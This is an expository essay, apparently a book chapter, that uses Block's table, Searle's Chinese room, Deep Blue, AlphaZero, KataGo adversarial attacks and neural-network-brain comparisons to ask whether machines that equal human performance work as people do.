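McDermott estimates that, even with strict limits on what the interrogator may type, each turn would allow about 10^367 possible inputs. A tree covering fifty exchanges would then have more than 10^17,000 branching points. No team could write it, but he describes another way it could arise. Suppose someone has a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind and is as intelligent as she is. Programmers routinely speed up programs by doing some of the work in advance. If they did this for every possible input, step by step, they would eventually turn the model into Block's table. The behaviour would stay the same throughout, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the intelligence would disappear. He concludes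 that the table might be intelligent after all.

The lack of a sharp boundary is weak evidence for this conclusion. Removing sand from a heap grain by grain eventually leaves no heap, even though no single grain makes the difference. A more specific difficulty is that, to work out what to store in each branch, the programmers have to find out how the model would react to that input, which seems to require running the part of it that reacts. If running the model is thinking, the thinking took place while they were making the table. The finished machine only retrieves the results, just as it would if Block's team had written them.

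### A machine that fits in the universe

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that a real conversation could rule it out. The first part of his two-part argument concerns what a sample of conversations shows about the rest. Suppose a machine could reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. Shieber calculates that its chance of replying sensibly in three-quarters of a random sample of 100 would be less than about 1 in 500. With a sample of 1,000, the chance would be about 1 in 10^27. A machine that does this well therefore almost certainly has a general capacity to reply sensibly.

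The second part concerns storage. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, and so does the storage a machine would need to memorise replies to half of them. Physicists estimate that the observable universe could hold at most about 10^120 bits, and Shieber allowed 10^200 to be safe. If English carries about five bits per word, there are more than 10^200 possible conversations of 140 words, which take less than a minute to speak. A complete table of replies would not fit in the universe, so a machine that passes enough tests of that length cannot be relying on one.

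The estimate depends on drawing conversations at random from all possible ones, but real interrogators tend to ask about the weather, their families and whether they are talking to a machine. A program with stored replies to common questions might do well against them and fail on most other questions. Shieber acknowledges a version of this problem, in which a judge keeps to subjects the machine can handle and an onlooker may be impressed by a conversation that shows nothing about the machine's general capacity.

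He also adapts the story of Jones, using a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once. It sends each judge's messages to the other, so both judges have a sensible conversation with a person. Two simultaneous tests may therefore be no better than one, and may be no evidence at all.

Shieber's argument answers Block's example where these conditions hold, but he does not claim to have proved that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. His argument also does not show that the machine uses the same procedure as people. Both ways of sorting cards are general capacities, and Block's people and Martians could both pass every test that Shieber describes.

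### The Chinese room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle published an objection that applies however sophisticated the machine's procedure is. He aimed it at programs that answered questions about stories. In one such story, a man in a restaurant is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a person will say no, although the story never says so. Some researchers claimed that a program that gave the same answer understood the story, and that its workings explained how people understand stories.

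Searle imagined carrying out such a program himself. He sits in a locked room with baskets of Chinese characters, which he cannot read, and a book of rules in English. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. He compares the shapes of the characters, follows the rules, and passes other characters back. His answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, yet he does not even know that he is being asked questions. Since he does everything a computer running the program does and still does not understand Chinese, Searle concluded that no computer understands Chinese merely by running a program.

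Block had argued that his machine was unintelligent because it used the wrong kind of process. Searle's argument was meant to apply whatever the process. He argued that even if his rule book described the procedure Chinese speakers use, he could follow it without understanding Chinese. If he is right, a machine's skill could have the same cause as a person's, at the level of procedure, without the machine understanding anything. The Martians are the opposite case, because they understand without sharing our procedure.

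The best-known answer is the systems reply, which attributes the understanding of Chinese to the whole system, including the rule book, the baskets of characters and the notes Searle makes as he works. On this view, Searle plays the part of a computer's central processor, and nobody supposed that the processor alone understands anything. McDermott similarly accuses Block of considering only the simple program that searches the table and ignoring the table itself.

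Searle replied that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and answer Chinese questions outside the room. He would still understand no Chinese. He argued that the system could not understand it either, because everything in the system would now be inside him.

Something can be true of a part of a person without being true of the person. A woman's kidneys respond to the amount of salt in her blood, but she does not know how much salt there is. Similarly, a system that Searle carries in his head might understand Chinese even though he does not. He and the system would certainly be poorly connected. If someone told him in Chinese that his coat was on fire, he might produce an appropriate reply in Chinese but leave the coat on because he had not understood the warning.

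This reply shows that Searle's conclusion does not follow, but not that the system understands. People who already believe that the right program is enough for understanding will probably say that it does, and people who doubt this will find it absurd that memorising a rule book could give one body a second mind. Searle thought that machines could think, because he regarded the brain as a machine. In his view, brains produce understanding through their biological powers, and a program that simulates those powers does not reproduce them, just as a simulated fire does not burn anything down. He did not say which biological powers matter, so his view gives no way to check whether a machine built from other materials has them.

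Block's position lies between the two. He had his own doubts about functionalism but thought that some systems in which little people shuffle symbols would be intelligent. He suggested that intelligence depends on whether the causal relations among a system's states mirror those among ours. In the Chinese room, those relations would depend on the contents of the rule book, which Searle deliberately left open.

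### When "the same function" says too little

Searle also objected that the systems reply would credit almost anything with a mind. His stomach takes things in, processes them and produces an output, so someone could describe it as running a program. Functionalists had already made a similar complaint about behaviourists. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block calls this fault "liberalism", ascribing mental properties to things that lack them, and argues that functionalists commit it too. He gives the example of a robot whose brain is an army of people, each doing the job of one square in a table that describes a person's mental states.

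Putnam, who had by then rejected functionalism, gave an extreme version of the problem in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a calculator goes through five states while it multiplies 12 by 13, and a rock in the sun warms through five successive temperatures. Someone could pair each temperature, in order, with one of the calculator's states. Under this description, the rock has gone through the same states in the same order. If that were enough for two things to have the same function, every rock would have the same function as every calculator.

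David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the pairing must also hold for inputs the system did not receive. If someone had asked for 12 × 14, the calculator would have gone through different states, but the rock would have warmed up in the same way. This requirement excludes the rock but not a stored table, which would also have given a different answer to a different question.

A pure table has no part that does the same job in many different cases. Erasing one entry from a table of products spoils the answer to one problem, whereas disabling the part of a calculator that carries digits spoils every answer that needs carrying. Likewise, if a machine keeps the interrogator's name in one place, altering it there would make the machine get the name wrong throughout the conversation. Causing the same error in Block's table would require changing an enormous number of separate replies. "Adds the columns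 and carries the tens" is therefore a useful functional description because it fits the calculator and not the table, while "takes in two numbers and gives their product" is too coarse because it fits both.

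## Chess and Go programs that beat people, 1958–2026

Chess gave researchers a way to test whether a machine can match people only by working as they do. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They allowed that somebody might instead find a device that was to human thinking as the wheel is to the leg, very effective but quite different. Such a device could play excellent chess without showing how people think, but they saw no sign of one.

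In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon doubted that anyone would find a way to play good chess that was quite unlike a person's, because the number of possible lines grows so quickly. A typical position allows about thirty moves, so there are about 30^4, or 810,000, ways to play the next two moves on each side, and about 729 million ways to play the next three. They thought a machine would have to pick out the few lines worth examining, as people do. Their own program proposed moves that served particular goals, such as controlling the centre of the board.

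In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess and do nothing else. He thought any program that good would have "general intelligence", and when someone offered it a game it might answer, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." After a computer had beaten the world champion, the computer scientist Davis recalled this passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and said it had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979.

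Hofstadter would be wrong if a program that could only play chess beat the best players. If the program won by methods unlike a person's, Newell, Shaw and Simon would not get what they had hoped for from chess. To compare its methods with a person's, someone had to find out how people play.

### What a chess master sees

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. He expected masters to look further ahead or consider more moves than weaker players. He found no large difference in either, but the masters spent their time on better moves.

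He did find a difference in memory. Masters who saw a position for five seconds could put nearly every piece back in its place, and weaker players could not. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the experiment with a master, a strong amateur (a "Class A" player in the American ratings) and a beginner. They used real positions with 24 to 26 pieces, and other positions in which they had put the same pieces on squares chosen at random. The average numbers of pieces that each player replaced correctly after one look were roughly as follows:

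| Position | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a real game | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Random | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

Chase and Simon concluded that the master saw familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembered each group as one item. A better memory alone should have helped him on both kinds of board. People can hold only about five items in short-term memory, so a master who recalls more than twenty pieces must be storing four or five in each chunk.

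The timing with which the players placed the pieces gave some support to this idea. They tended to put down several quickly and then pause, and Chase and Simon took a pause of two seconds or more to mark the start of a new chunk. Chase and Simon also tested a simpler explanation, that the master remembered whole games. He recognised four of the nine positions in a further test, but recalled 83 per cent of the pieces in those and 79 per cent in the others, so recognising the game hardly helped.

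Chess masters recall random positions slightly better than weaker players do, though textbooks repeated for twenty years that they have no such advantage. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected thirteen experiments and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in all but one, Chase and Simon's. If skill made no difference, a result at least that one-sided would happen by chance less than twice in a thousand times. The advantage is about one extra piece for every 400 rating points, compared with five on real positions.

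This correction supports the theory of chunks. Someone who knows tens of thousands of groups of pieces should occasionally find one on a random board, and when Gobet and Simon gave a computer model more chunks, it also recalled slightly more of the random boards.

*The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search in Time-Constrained Expert Problem Solving* (1996), by the same two psychologists, gives better evidence about how players choose moves than memory for boards does. It examines exhibitions in which Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played several strong opponents at once. He had much less time for each move than in a tournament, yet his results suggested a drop of only about 100 rating points. If his strength had come mainly from calculating long lines of play, it should have dropped much more.

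### How Deep Blue chose its moves

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match in May 1997. Like most chess programs of its time, it used minimax, a procedure that assumes the opponent will always make the most damaging reply.

Suppose White can take a knight with the queen or move a rook to an open file, a column with no pawns on it. The program counts a knight as 3 points, a queen as 9, and a well-placed rook as a small bonus. It looks one move ahead for each side and considers two replies to each of White's moves:

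| White's move | Black's reply | Score for White |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes knight | Pawn takes queen | 3 − 9 = −6 |
| Queen takes knight | King moves | +3 |
| Rook to open file | Rook opposes it | +0.1 |
| Rook to open file | King moves | +0.3 |

The value of each White move is its score after Black's best reply, which is −6 for taking the knight and +0.1 for moving the rook. White picks the higher of these:

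max[min(−6, 3), min(0.1, 0.3)] = max(−6, 0.1) = 0.1

The program therefore moves the rook. If it has already found that the rook move guarantees 0.1, it can save work by dropping the queen move as soon as it finds that the pawn can take the queen, because no other reply could make the queen move better for White.

A program that stopped after White's first move would score the capture as +3 and lose its queen. Deep Blue avoided such mistakes by following exchanges until the position was quiet before adding up the score. Chase and Simon's master similarly complained that he could not get the "sense" of a position in the middle of an exchange. But this similarity is weak evidence that he and Deep Blue used the same procedure, because anyone who counts the pieces halfway through an exchange gets a misleading total.

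Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe the machine they built, which had 480 chips designed for chess. In its longer searches during the match, it examined an average of 126 million positions a second. In three minutes it could follow every line for about twelve moves, six by each side, and some lines much further. It scored the position at the end of each line by adding up the values of about 8,000 features, from a piece on a particular square to the safety of the king. The team set most of these values by hand, with advice from grandmasters.

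Deep Blue could examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), co-written with Seirawan, Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata estimated that a person choosing a move almost certainly never examines more than 1,000 branches. They described Deep Blue's basic strategy as "not meant to imitate a human".

Simon and Munakata did not think that speed alone explained Deep Blue's improvement between its 1996 loss to Kasparov and the rematch, by which time it was about twice as fast. They estimated that after the program discarded useless lines, it had four or five continuations to follow at each step. Doubling the speed would then let it see only half a step further, or a little less (log 2 / log 4 to log 2 / log 5). Yet grandmasters thought it played quite differently. Simon and Munakata attributed most of the improvement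 to chess knowledge, and the builders did spend most of the year between the matches working on how the program scored positions.

So Deep Blue and Kasparov shared some knowledge, such as the value of a rook on an open file. There was good reason to expect this because grandmasters had helped choose what went into the machine, and Sober allowed this kind of reason for expecting similarities between people with the same teacher. But Kasparov used the knowledge to find a few moves worth thinking about, while Deep Blue used it to score billions of positions it had reached by calculation.

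The match went against Hofstadter's prediction. Stronger evidence that a program could beat anyone came in 2006, when Deep Fritz, which could only play chess, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4 to 2 on an ordinary computer. Deep Blue's single win had been narrow, and IBM soon retired the machine. Hofstadter later changed his view of what such victories mean. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess but denies that this tells us anything about how people do. Such programs fit the 1958 comparison to the wheel, which works well but differently from a leg.

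### The aeroplane and the chess room

Kasparov had drawn the opposite conclusion from a single move. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, published in Time, he describes a game in the 1996 match in which Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn. People often do this for an advantage they can feel but not calculate, whereas computers were known for rarely giving up material. The move stunned him, and he thought he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table.

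Kasparov learned afterwards that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back, so by its calculations it had not sacrificed anything. The move was good evidence of human judgement only on the assumption that a machine could not calculate that far.

*How Hard Is Chess*, published in Time during the rematch, suggests that a computer able to beat the magazine's readers may be thinking, since "no human being can play chess without thinking". That may well be true of human beings, but it does not follow that a machine must think to play. The Turk's play did involve thinking, because a man hidden inside chose the moves.

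Critics used the same difference to argue that Deep Blue was not intelligent. A May 1997 Humanist discussion, *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, quotes Murray Campbell, one of the machine's builders, as saying there was "no psychology at work" in it. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, replied that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it does not flap its wings. He did not consider Deep Blue intelligent, because it was so narrow that it could not pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. But he thought it wrong to disqualify the machine for searching "blindly", since any explanation of intelligence has to end in steps that are not themselves intelligent.

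McDermott also asked how people know that grandmasters do not examine 200 million positions a second. People usually answer that grandmasters are not aware of doing so, but he pointed out that people are unaware of most of what happens in their brains. He is right about introspection, but the evidence for recognition comes from what masters remember and how little their play suffers when they have to hurry. McDermott himself doubted that grandmasters search as Deep Blue did. He suggested that a grandmaster might compare the board with 10,000 remembered positions, and that this would look just as laborious if we could watch it.

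McDermott's comparison with flight extends further than he took it. A gliding gull and an aeroplane both stay up because air flowing past their wings pushes them upwards, but they drive themselves forward differently. Deep Blue and Kasparov likewise shared a coarse procedure, comparing the consequences of possible moves, but they chose which consequences to look at in different ways. Someone can accept that Deep Blue thought about chess and still say that much of its skill had a different cause from Kasparov's.

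In his 1999 review *I Married a Computer*, Searle wrote that Kasparov was consciously looking at a chessboard and trying to work out his next move. The computer, he argued, had only meaningless symbols, which might as well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. In a chess version of his Chinese room, a man with a good enough rule book wins games but "understands nothing of chess". ImperialViolet's *Jon Searle* (2002), a hostile blog post, quotes the review at length.

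The blogger replied that he could rename the pieces, replace them with numbered bits of paper, and finally keep the numbers in his head, and he would still be playing chess. This shows that chess does not depend on what the pieces look like. But he would know throughout that he was playing a game and trying to win it, and Searle denied that the machine had this knowledge.

Searle's remark about baseball is easier to answer. Each of Deep Blue's chips contained an eight-by-eight array wired to produce legal chess moves, which its builders called "effectively a silicon chessboard". Deep Blue's symbols could stand only for something with the same structure as chess, which baseball does not have. Searle could still say that structure is not meaning, but that would repeat the dispute about the Chinese room.

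A month after the review, Searle made the same point in a letter to The New York Review of Books, using the example of his pocket calculator, which gave better answers than he did but had none of his conscious thoughts. He added that once we know a computer works by shuffling symbols, its behaviour is "no evidence at all for consciousness". This stronger claim depends on his further view that shuffling symbols cannot be enough for consciousness. The match was not evidence for or against that view, and losing every game would not have changed whether the computer was conscious.

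### A program that taught itself

For twenty years after Deep Blue, strong chess programs combined fast search with human knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned without human games or hand-picked features. David Silver and colleagues described in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go Through Self-Play* (2018) how they gave it the rules and had it play millions of games against itself. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

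AlphaZero has a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units whose connections change during training. For any position the network gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search then uses these to decide which lines to try. At each point it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result so far of lines that begin with that move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability that the network gave the move at first sight. N is the number of lines tried from this position, n is the number that began with this move, and c is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried 100 lines:

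| Move | Q | P | n | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 89 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 9 | 0.40 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | −0.17 |

The search tries B next because the network initially rated it as reasonable and it has had few trials, although A has done better so far. The search doesn't try C, which had a poor initial rating and has done badly. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often, here A. During training, Silver and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the network to bring its initial ratings of moves closer to the search's findings, and its estimates closer to the results of the games.

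AlphaZero's search is more like that of de Groot's masters than Deep Blue's was, because a quick impression of the position picks out the moves that deserve attention. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, or about 11 million in three minutes. This was roughly two thousand times fewer than Deep Blue, but still at least ten thousand times more than a person. The similarity is in the design of the search, and is little evidence of how those impressions form. A master's impressions come from familiar groups of pieces, but finding out what AlphaZero's come from required looking inside the network.

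### Human concepts in AlphaZero, and new ones

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to study AlphaZero's network, with the help of former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. A probe is a simple formula for predicting something about a position, such as whether a king is safe, from the activity in one part of the network. The researchers fit the formula to many positions and test it on others. If it predicts those correctly, that part of the network carries the information in a fairly accessible form.

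"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" found that probes could predict many human chess concepts, including material advantage and threats, and that most of these concepts appeared within a fairly short period of training. AlphaZero also learned roughly the piece values that beginners are taught, with a queen worth about nine pawns and a rook about five, although no one had given it those values.

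One explanation is that the rules make queens powerful, so anything that learns to play well will learn to value them. This does not count against a shared cause, because two players can arrive separately at the same way of judging a position. It matters more whether AlphaZero uses the information when it chooses a move, which a probe alone cannot show.

Recorded human chess began with a few favourite openings and became more varied, whereas AlphaZero started by trying all kinds of openings and gradually settled on fewer. People and programs that end up with similar concepts may therefore have acquired them in a different order.

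In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They searched for patterns in the network's activity that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from inferior ones, and kept those more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. To eliminate patterns that could not be taught, they also required that a weaker version of the program improve after training on positions that showed the pattern.

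Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions chosen to illustrate these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves in some of these positions, then tried new positions of the same kinds. All four did better on the new positions. The study was small and had no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from the new positions being easier.

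If the improvement did come from the concepts, it complicates the idea that excellence is either human or alien. Before the lesson, AlphaZero was stronger partly because of something the grandmasters lacked, as Montaigne supposed of the animals that surpass us. Afterwards, the grandmasters may have had part of it too. However, a grandmaster can learn to find the right kind of move for her own reasons. The researchers could test this with positions where her reason and AlphaZero's lead to different moves.

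### Looking ahead without a search

AlphaZero looks ahead because its designers gave it a search procedure. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to predict Stockfish's evaluations and let it choose moves without searching. It reached a rating of 2895, a grandmaster's level, in fast online games against people. Such a network might seem to work by recognition alone.

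Erik Jenner and colleagues found that this may be wrong, at least for another network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), they studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with its search switched off. They used puzzles in which the right move works only because of a later one. They replaced the network's activity for a single square with its activity from a slightly altered position, and measured how much its choice of move changed. The change was unusually large when the square was the destination of the move the player would make after the opponent's reply. A probe also predicted this later move correctly in 92 per cent of the puzzles.

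The replacement experiment is the more important of the two because it applies Mill's Method of Difference. The two runs differ only in the activity at one square, so that activity must have helped cause the choice. Unlike any amount of good play, this result supports the conclusion that the network used information about a future move to help find the present one.

The puzzles all had forced sequences that the network could solve, so they do not show how it plays in quiet positions. Diogo Cruz's *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025) extended the work and found signs that the network could use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and take account of more than one line, though this varied greatly between positions.

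People take longer to look further ahead. The network passes every position through the same number of steps, so it spends no more time on a deep combination than on an obvious capture. Both use information about what will happen later, so at a coarse level their skill has the same cause. The detailed process is probably different, but neither experiment compared the network's process with people's.

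### Go programs and a mistake that amateurs avoid

Computers took longer to beat top players at Go than at chess. In Go, two players place stones on a grid and try to surround territory and each other's stones. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by 4 to 1 in March 2016. In the second game it played a move that astonished the commentators. Cade Metz reported in *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (Wired, 2016) that AlphaGo had calculated the chance of a person playing that move as about 1 in 10,000.

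AlphaGo put the chance of a person playing its move 37, in the second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, at about one in 10,000. That figure does not prove that AlphaGo had an unhuman mind, because AlphaGo gave about the same chance to a brilliant move that Lee himself played in the fourth game, which he won. A move that people rarely play is good evidence against a human cause only if some rival cause makes it much more likely.

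The programs' mistakes were more informative. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that learned mainly by playing itself. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, but ordinary amateurs beat it easily. Its odd play led KataGo to evaluate a large group of its own stones as safe until it was too late to save them. One of the researchers, a good amateur, learned to beat strong programs the same way without a computer's help.

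The kind of mistake KataGo made is strong evidence that it judged the safety of stones by a different procedure from people, because a person strong enough to beat champions would almost never overlook a danger that an amateur can see. Losing would not be enough to show this difference. Nobody has played millions of games against one unchanging person in search of a weakness, and the attempt might well find one. People also learn from a defeat, while KataGo stayed the same from game to game.

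Leibniz's point about animals and traps applies here, because the odd play presented KataGo with a group that looked safe but wasn't.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One was to train KataGo on positions that showed the weakness. Another was to train it against an attacker, train a new attacker against the improved version, and repeat. The third was to replace its network with one of a different design. Some of these versions resisted the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same trick.

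The new network's failure suggests that the weakness is not specific to one design. It may come from how the programs learn, because a program that plays only good opponents, or itself, seldom meets positions that no sensible player would allow. The other failures suggest that extra training helped KataGo recognise more examples of the danger but did not produce a rule that covered them all. An amateur has such a rule. She counts the empty points next to the threatened stones, which works even for a group whose shape she has never seen.

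## Whether better neural networks work more like people, 2014–2026

KataGo reached a superhuman level at Go without the rule that amateurs use to tell when their stones are in danger. Some neuroscientists and computer scientists expect such cases to be exceptions. They argue that a very hard task, such as recognising objects in photographs, can be done well in only a few ways, so a brain and a neural network that both succeed probably work in similar ways. If they are right, Montaigne's inference from similar effects to similar faculties gets stronger as the task gets harder.

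### Fewer ways to do harder things

In a paper published online in 2021 and in a journal in 2024, the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins named this idea the contravariance principle, because the number of solutions goes down as the difficulty goes up. They count one task as harder than another if every system that can do the first can also do the second. Many different networks could tell one simple shape from another on a grey background, but far fewer could sort photographs of real scenes into a thousand kinds of object. Cao and Yamins compare this to fins, which evolved separately in several lineages of swimming animals and look alike because they do the same job.

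They offered the principle as a guide to research and named some exceptions. A structure may be common in nature only because many species inherited it, and a network does not face a brain's limits on energy and materials.

Ruling out some solutions also doesn't always make the remaining ones more alike. If we remove 2 to 99 from the numbers 1 to 100, the two left are as far apart as possible. Requiring a method to sort every possible list of cards rules out a table of stored answers, but still allows both repeatedly finding the lowest card and merging sorted groups. A tight time limit on long lists would rule out the first of these two methods. So what we can infer from success depends on which rival methods the task rules out, as well as how many.

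*Contravariance Theory* (2026) treats the original principle as an informal idea and proves a mathematical version of it. The theorems concern minimal networks, roughly those no larger than the task requires. For two common types of network, the activity of one minimal network is a linear function of the activity of another, so the activity of each unit in one is a weighted sum of the activities of units in the other. Most working networks are probably larger than they need to be, and most brains may be too.

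A further difficulty arises when networks outperform people. Suppose people can identify 90 per cent of a set of pictures, and we look for systems that can identify 99 per cent. The human visual system is not among them, so the principle gives us a reason to expect the successful networks to resemble each other, but no reason to expect them to resemble us. They might still resemble us if people fall short only because their attention wanders, like someone who uses the school method of multiplication and makes slips.

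### How alike are two patterns of activity?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the broader claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, trained on different data, are converging on one statistical model of the world. They compare this model to the ideal reality behind the shadows in Plato's cave. One of their reasons is the contravariance principle, which applies because a network that does many tasks must satisfy the demands of all of them. Another is that a large network can represent more possible solutions than a small one, so two large networks are more likely to both find the best one.

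A network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, one for each unit in a layer. To compare two networks, researchers look at which pictures produce similar lists in each. They don't compare the networks unit by unit, because the twelfth unit in one has no particular connection with the twelfth unit in the other.

Huh and colleagues measured the alignment between two networks by comparing nearest neighbours. Suppose one network's responses to a photograph of a fox are most like its responses to a dog and a wolf, while another's are most like its responses to a dog and a cat. They share one neighbour out of two, so that photograph scores 0.5, and their alignment is the average score over all the photographs. With 1,000 photographs and ten neighbours for each, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance.

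Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tests were also more alike. They then compared vision networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that a vision network also represented as similar. But the scores reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether that is strong alignment.

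In 2026 several papers questioned whether the rising scores showed convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that simply making networks wider or deeper can raise their similarity scores. One cause is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with ten layers each give 100 pairs, and two with fifty layers each give 2,500, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by chance.

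To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that the two networks' responses to the same picture no longer lined up. They required real scores to exceed the scores from shuffled data. After the correction, measures that compare all the distances among the pictures largely stopped showing convergence. The networks still matched on which pictures were neighbours, but not on how close those neighbours were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures of overall distances and of neighbours differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

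Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best score over many layers, so the networks may be converging globally after all. But *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that better performance goes with greater similarity only on the nearest-neighbour measure.

Some of the similarity between networks has causes other than skill. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion adjustable connections and finds that untrained networks are more alike than trained ones. Untrained networks cannot do the task, so their similarity must come from their shared design. The trained models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning tended to fail. These results are hard to explain with the convergence argument,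 which attributes similarity to success.

Even perfect agreement about neighbours would not show that two networks respond to the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the hypothesis needs an account of what determines a representation's content. For example, one network might group foxes, dogs and wolves together because it detects animals, and another because it detects fur. Testing both networks on a hairless dog or a fur coat would reveal the difference.

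### Networks and monkey neurons

In 2014 Yamins and colleagues reported the result that made many neuroscientists take the convergence argument seriously. They showed the same pictures to monkeys and neural networks, and compared the networks with neurons in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area important for recognising objects. For each neuron, the researchers used some of the pictures to find the weighted sum of a network's units that best matched the neuron's activity, then tested that sum on pictures they had held back.

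Networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons' activity better, even without training on brain data. The best network accounted for about half of the explainable variation. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), if the convergence extends to brains, larger models and models trained on more kinds of task should match brain activity better still.

In vision, more accurate networks stopped being better at predicting brain activity. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, mention an earlier comparison that found a correlation of 0.92 between networks' accuracy at recognition and how well they predicted neural activity, although the link was already weaker among the most accurate networks. They tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys and found that the more accurate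 ones now tended to predict the neurons' activity less well. A network that scored 84.9 per cent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, predicted it no better than one that scored 74.3 per cent. The recordings covered only 14 pictures per monkey, but the same trend appeared in three public sets of recordings.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that networks became better models of the neurons as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70 per cent, then became worse as it rose further. In a further test of hundreds of networks, 111 recognised objects about as well as people, and four did better. One of those four, from 2023, predicted the neurons about as well as a network from 2019. Because only four networks outperformed people, and all came from one family, the study provides little evidence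 about superhuman vision in particular. But it does show that networks need not keep becoming better models of the neurons as their skill increases.

The likely reason is that the newer networks use different features. People playing an online game called ClickMe marked the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object, and researchers compared these with the parts that most affected each network's decision. The network that matched people best had middling accuracy and accounted for about half of the variation in their choices. More accurate networks relied more on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. A watermark can help identify an object if most pictures of it come from the same photo agency, but it doesn't help find that object in a real kitchen.

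In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to recognise objects while relying on the parts of the pictures that people had marked. These networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons better than any of the others, and the training did not reduce their accuracy. Networks can therefore recognise objects well with either the human features or their usual ones, and the task is not hard enough to force a choice between them. Changing the training was enough to improve the match with the neurons, so the networks' designs were not the main obstacle.

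### The same score with different mistakes

Two systems can identify the same number of pictures and fail on different ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann measured this with error consistency. They counted how often a person and a network were both right or both wrong about the same picture, and then corrected for the agreement that chance would produce:

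κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that a person and a network each get 80 pictures right out of 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on about 64 and both wrong on about 4, so chance agreement is 0.68. If they agree on 70 pictures, κ is 0.02 / 0.32, or about 0.06. If they agree on 90, κ is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. Their accuracy is the same in both cases, but only the higher κ suggests that the same pictures are difficult for both.

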